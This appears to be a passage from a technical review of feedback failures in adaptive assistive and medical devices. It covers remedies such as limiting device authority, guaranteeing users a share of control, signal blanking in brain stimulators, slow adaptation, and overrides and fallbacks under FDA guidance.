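Limiting the size or length of an action weakens its effect on the user's state. This is one of the few remedies that work even if the classifier is confidently and persistently wrong. In the stress model, for example, lowering the device's authority from 0.4 to 0.2 removed the stressed resting state.

Limiting how long actions can continue can free a user from lock-in without weakening each action. In the stress model, a forced two-step pause after every ten steps would release a locked-in user, as long as the readings during and after the pause were accurate. It would also leave a user who was tense for other reasons without help during each pause.

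Some actions have no useful weaker version. A shock too weak to end ventricular fibrillation only hurts the patient and delays treatment.

When the user can steer, the designer can guarantee them a minimum share of control. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a robot arm on a wheelchair that learns everyday tasks from its user. In a common failure, the user steers towards the fridge, but the robot has learned only how to reach cups. It treats the steering as a mistake and pulls the arm back towards a cup, however often the user tries. SARI avoids this by returning control to the user when their movements don't resemble any earlier session.

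Like Zurek's arm, SARI mixes the two commands, but here β is the robot's share:

movement = β × robot's command + (1 − β) × user's command

A simplified case shows why a minimum share for the user limits the error. Suppose the user wants a cup and the robot wrongly steers towards a handle 30 centimetres away, each at a speed proportional to the distance from their own target. The arm stops where the two commands cancel out. If x is its distance from the cup, then

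β(30 − x) = (1 − β)x, so x = 30β

The arm stops 24 centimetres from the cup with β = 0.8 and 6 centimetres away with β = 0.2. With β = 1, it goes to the handle whatever the user does. If the user notices the error and pushes twice as hard, the distance at β = 0.5 falls from 15 to 10 centimetres.

Jonnavittula and colleagues prove a more general result, that the error is "uniformly ultimately bounded", meaning that wherever the arm starts, it eventually comes within a certain radius of the user's goal and stays there. The radius depends on how much the user's commands vary and on how closely the current task resembles those the robot has learned. The guarantee rules out an error that keeps growing, but not a large, steady one, such as an arm always stopping 15 centimetres from a cup, too far away to pick it up.

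In three user studies, the last a pilot with one disabled user, SARI matched existing methods on known tasks and outperformed them on new ones. These results support the design as a whole but do not isolate the benefit of a minimum share. A drawback of that share is that it passes part of a user's tremor on to the arm.

People can have a share of control over a stress detector even without a joystick. The coach could offer a rest instead of stopping the exercise. A calm cyclist would decline, so a false label would cause only a brief question, although frequent questions could also become irritating.

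### Keeping the device's own action out of the signal

Li and colleagues described self-triggering in brain stimulators as an engineering problem. *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces* (Ansó, Benjaber and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings of it in patients. The study tested an experimental implant for Parkinson's disease that stimulates the brain during bursts of beta activity, a rhythm linked to stiffness and slow movement. The bursts can follow each other within about half a second, so the device has to react quickly.

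In all three patients tested, the classifier started to respond to the device's stimulation instead of the brain's activity. Stimulation rose from zero to its normal strength in 200 to 300 milliseconds. This change added a disturbance of more than 50 microvolts to the signal, over ten times the size of the brain rhythm. The classifier labelled the disturbance as another burst, so stimulation switched on and off at a pace set by its own transitions.

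Blanking can break this loop by stopping the signal from affecting the next prediction. The implant used two kinds. One disconnected the amplifier for up to 2.5 milliseconds after each pulse, which removed much of the pulse itself but not the slower disturbance from a change in strength. The other made the classifier ignore its input for longer after each decision. Blanking of 700 milliseconds or more countered the self-triggering, but the device then missed the next real burst, and the patient received too little stimulation.

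Ansó and colleagues therefore drew up a checklist for the whole path from the electrode to the stimulator.

| Part | What to adjust |
|---|---|
| Position of the implant | Place it away from the heart, for example on the right side of the chest |
| Electrodes | Put matched sensing contacts on either side of the stimulating one |
| Amplifier | Blank it after each pulse, and use pulses that clear their charge quickly |
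| Signal processing | Balance precise timing against precise frequency |
| Classifier | Ignore the input for a set time after each decision |
| Stimulation | Control the speed and size of each change in strength |

Most of these changes reduce the disturbance before it reaches the classifier, so the blanking can be shorter. The first change would also have helped the tennis player whose stimulator responded to his heartbeat. The pulses that quickly clear their charge use more battery power.

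The team tested the checklist in a 72-year-old man. They used a filter that settles faster, analysed shorter stretches of signal and set the classifier's blanking to 550 milliseconds. They also let stimulation vary only between 2 and 2.6 milliamperes instead of starting from zero. In the published ten-second recording, the device no longer triggered itself, and the length of stimulation varied as it would if real bursts were controlling it. With the other changes in place, even 250 milliseconds of blanking would have been enough at one of the sharpest transitions.

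This is the most direct test of a remedy on a complete loop, but it is small. The team changed several settings at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The narrow range of stimulation probably helped a great deal, but it also limits how strongly the system can act. The test did not measure whether the man's symptoms improved.

Whether a device keeps acting during blanking also matters. In the stress model, a device that ignores its sensor for one step after a false alarm but keeps acting pushes a calm user past the tipping point. If it stops acting during that step, stress falls from 0.40 to 0.24. Blanking can't undo a real change in the user. The coach could ignore its skin sensor for a minute after an interruption, but a user who was still irritated afterward would get the same label as before.

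### Training on closed-loop data

If the classifier fails because the device's actions produce unfamiliar signals, retraining it on those signals can repair the link from signal to next prediction. A speech recogniser trained on users' spoken corrections would learn how people speak after an error, and a prosthetic leg trained on disturbed steps would learn how its wearer recovers. In both cases, the true label stays the same even though the signal is unfamiliar.

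Retraining can't repair lock-in, because an irritated cyclist really is stressed, and more data would only teach the coach to recognise the irritation it had caused. To avoid causing that irritation, the coach needs to recognise calm cycling, and its maker has to record what happened before each action as well as after it.

The labels must also come from outside the loop. SARI stores the user's joystick commands rather than the arm's movement, which combines those commands with the robot's own, so the robot does not learn to imitate its mistakes. A prosthetic leg can get better labels by waiting until a stride is over. One below-knee prosthesis labels each stride afterward, partly from the angle of the ankle while the foot was on the ground, and then updates its predictions. A powered knee and ankle that learned during use was tested on two able-bodied people whose data it had not been trained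 on. It made frequent errors at first and fewer as it collected their data. Such labels are safer than the classifier's own predictions, but a wrong mode could still change the ankle's movement and therefore affect the label.

The main drawback is that someone has to use the device while it still makes mistakes. A maker can reduce the risk with a harness, a limit on the device's authority or staged errors, but signals recorded in a harness may differ from those recorded on a real staircase.

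### Adapting slowly

A classifier that keeps learning during use can follow changes in its user, but the user is often adapting to the classifier at the same time. Suppose a muscle-controlled cursor misses its target by 1 unit. The user corrects 90% of the error on the next attempt, and the decoder independently corrects all of it. Together they overshoot, and the error becomes

1 − 0.9 − 1 = −0.9

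If the user and decoder respond the same way each time, the error keeps changing sign and is still about 0.35 after ten attempts. With a user who over-corrects by 20%, the error would grow to −1.2 and then 1.44. If the decoder corrects only 10% at a time, the careful user and the decoder remove the whole error in one attempt. The over-correcting user is left with an error of −0.3, which soon shrinks towards zero.

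Slow adaptation prevents the instability that overcorrection causes. Lippi's simulation is consistent with this, since small, capped updates kept the exoskeleton joint on course while fast, uncapped ones did not. However, a decoder that adapts slowly also takes longer to follow a real change, such as a loose electrode.

If retraining pushes errors in the same direction each time, smaller updates slow the growth of the bias but don't stop it. If full retraining multiplied a bias by 1.5, making only a tenth of the change each round would multiply it by 1.05. The bias would then take about 14 rounds to double instead of fewer than two. That gives the maker more time to notice the problem and fix the labels or actions that cause it, which is still necessary.

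### Override and safe fallback

An override lets a person interrupt the feedback loop, and a fallback is the mode the device returns to when automatic control stops. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers both. It gives guidance on devices that take measurements from the body and automatically adjust a treatment, such as insulin pumps, ventilators and machines that deliver anaesthetics.

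The FDA lists the guidance as final, but unlike the quality rules behind it, the guidance is not binding, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law. A new version of those rules, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect on 2 February 2026, after the guidance appeared, and the agency tells makers to check the current text.

Several of its recommendations bear directly on unstable feedback:

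- Makers should find out how quickly and how strongly patients respond, how much this varies between patients, and how it changes within one patient over time.
- They should account for every delay, and show that control stays stable across this range and when the device switches modes.
- If two loops act on the same patient, such as one for blood pressure and one for depth of anaesthesia, makers should study how each affects the other.
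- Each automatic mode needs defined conditions for starting and ending, and the user should be able to see which mode is active.

The FDA also warns that a sensor accurate enough to use by itself may not be accurate enough to control a treatment. The same caution applies to rules taken from clinical practice. If doctors in a study adjusted an infusion once an hour, a device that applies their rule more often may have different effects.

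The guidance makes no specific recommendations about machine learning and asks makers to discuss designs that use it with the agency. It says implanted devices may need further precautions, for example because they run for years. It applies only to medical devices, so it would not cover a robot coach sold purely for fitness.

Under its definition of fallback, a device switches to its fallback mode when it detects a fault, but in a self-sustaining loop, such as the rehabilitation robot's, every part may be working as designed. A device therefore needs other reasons to stop, such as too many actions in an hour. Ansó and colleagues suggest that future brain stimulators should detect self-triggering and switch to constant stimulation.

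A safe fallback is harder to find for some devices than for others. A stimulator for Parkinson's disease can fall back on constant stimulation, which is an established treatment, and an ankle exoskeleton can usually switch off. But a prosthetic knee can't simply switch off while it carries its wearer's weight, and even a switch to standing mode can feel unstable.

An override also needs someone who can use it in time. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes letting patients confirm through a mobile app whether they need treatment, so a person who feels well could hold off a needless shock. However, if treatment is delayed too long, a patient with a dangerous rhythm could faint and be unable to answer. The app is an untested concept. Professional supervision also has limits. The FDA warns that people may trust automation too much, watch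 it less closely and lose the skill to take over.

### Proposed conditions for regulating emotion

Devices that try to change how people feel have no comparable engineering guidance, but *The rise of super-emotional intelligence* (Bonnaire, Corona-Strauss and Strauss, 2026) proposes conditions for them. It argues that a closed loop does not automatically detect its own mistakes. The proposed system would continuously estimate the user's state and its own uncertainty, and predict how each possible action might change that state.

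The system would also have a limit on how many times it could intervene. When it was too uncertain, it could only ask, wait or do nothing. When it reached the limit, it would return to neutral behaviour, and it would refer the user to a human if there were signs of risk. The user would set the goal and could end the loop at any time.

One example is a hearing aid in a crowded restaurant. Sensors around the ear suggest that the wearer is struggling to follow a companion and getting frustrated, so the device reduces the background noise. After the conversation, the wearer rates how much effort it took. This rating is a check from outside the control loop, but the experiments on false feedback suggest that it would be less independent if the device had already told the wearer they were frustrated.

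Two of the conditions need more work. Bonnaire and colleagues ask for a "bounded" loop gain but give no limit, and a gain that never exceeds 3 is bounded even though an error could triple on each trip around the loop. They also want the device to cause only small changes compared with the user's natural ups and downs. This would limit the device's influence, but it would make both benefit and harm harder to detect.

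No study has tested the complete design. Bonnaire and colleagues propose removing the internal limits in an experiment to see whether false interventions or oscillation increase. They say the limits are unnecessary if neither increases. Meanwhile, they point out, the European Union's AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that impair people's autonomy, but it does not specify what a permitted device should try to achieve. The same hearing aid could keep its wearer agitated if its maker rewarded it for holding their attention.
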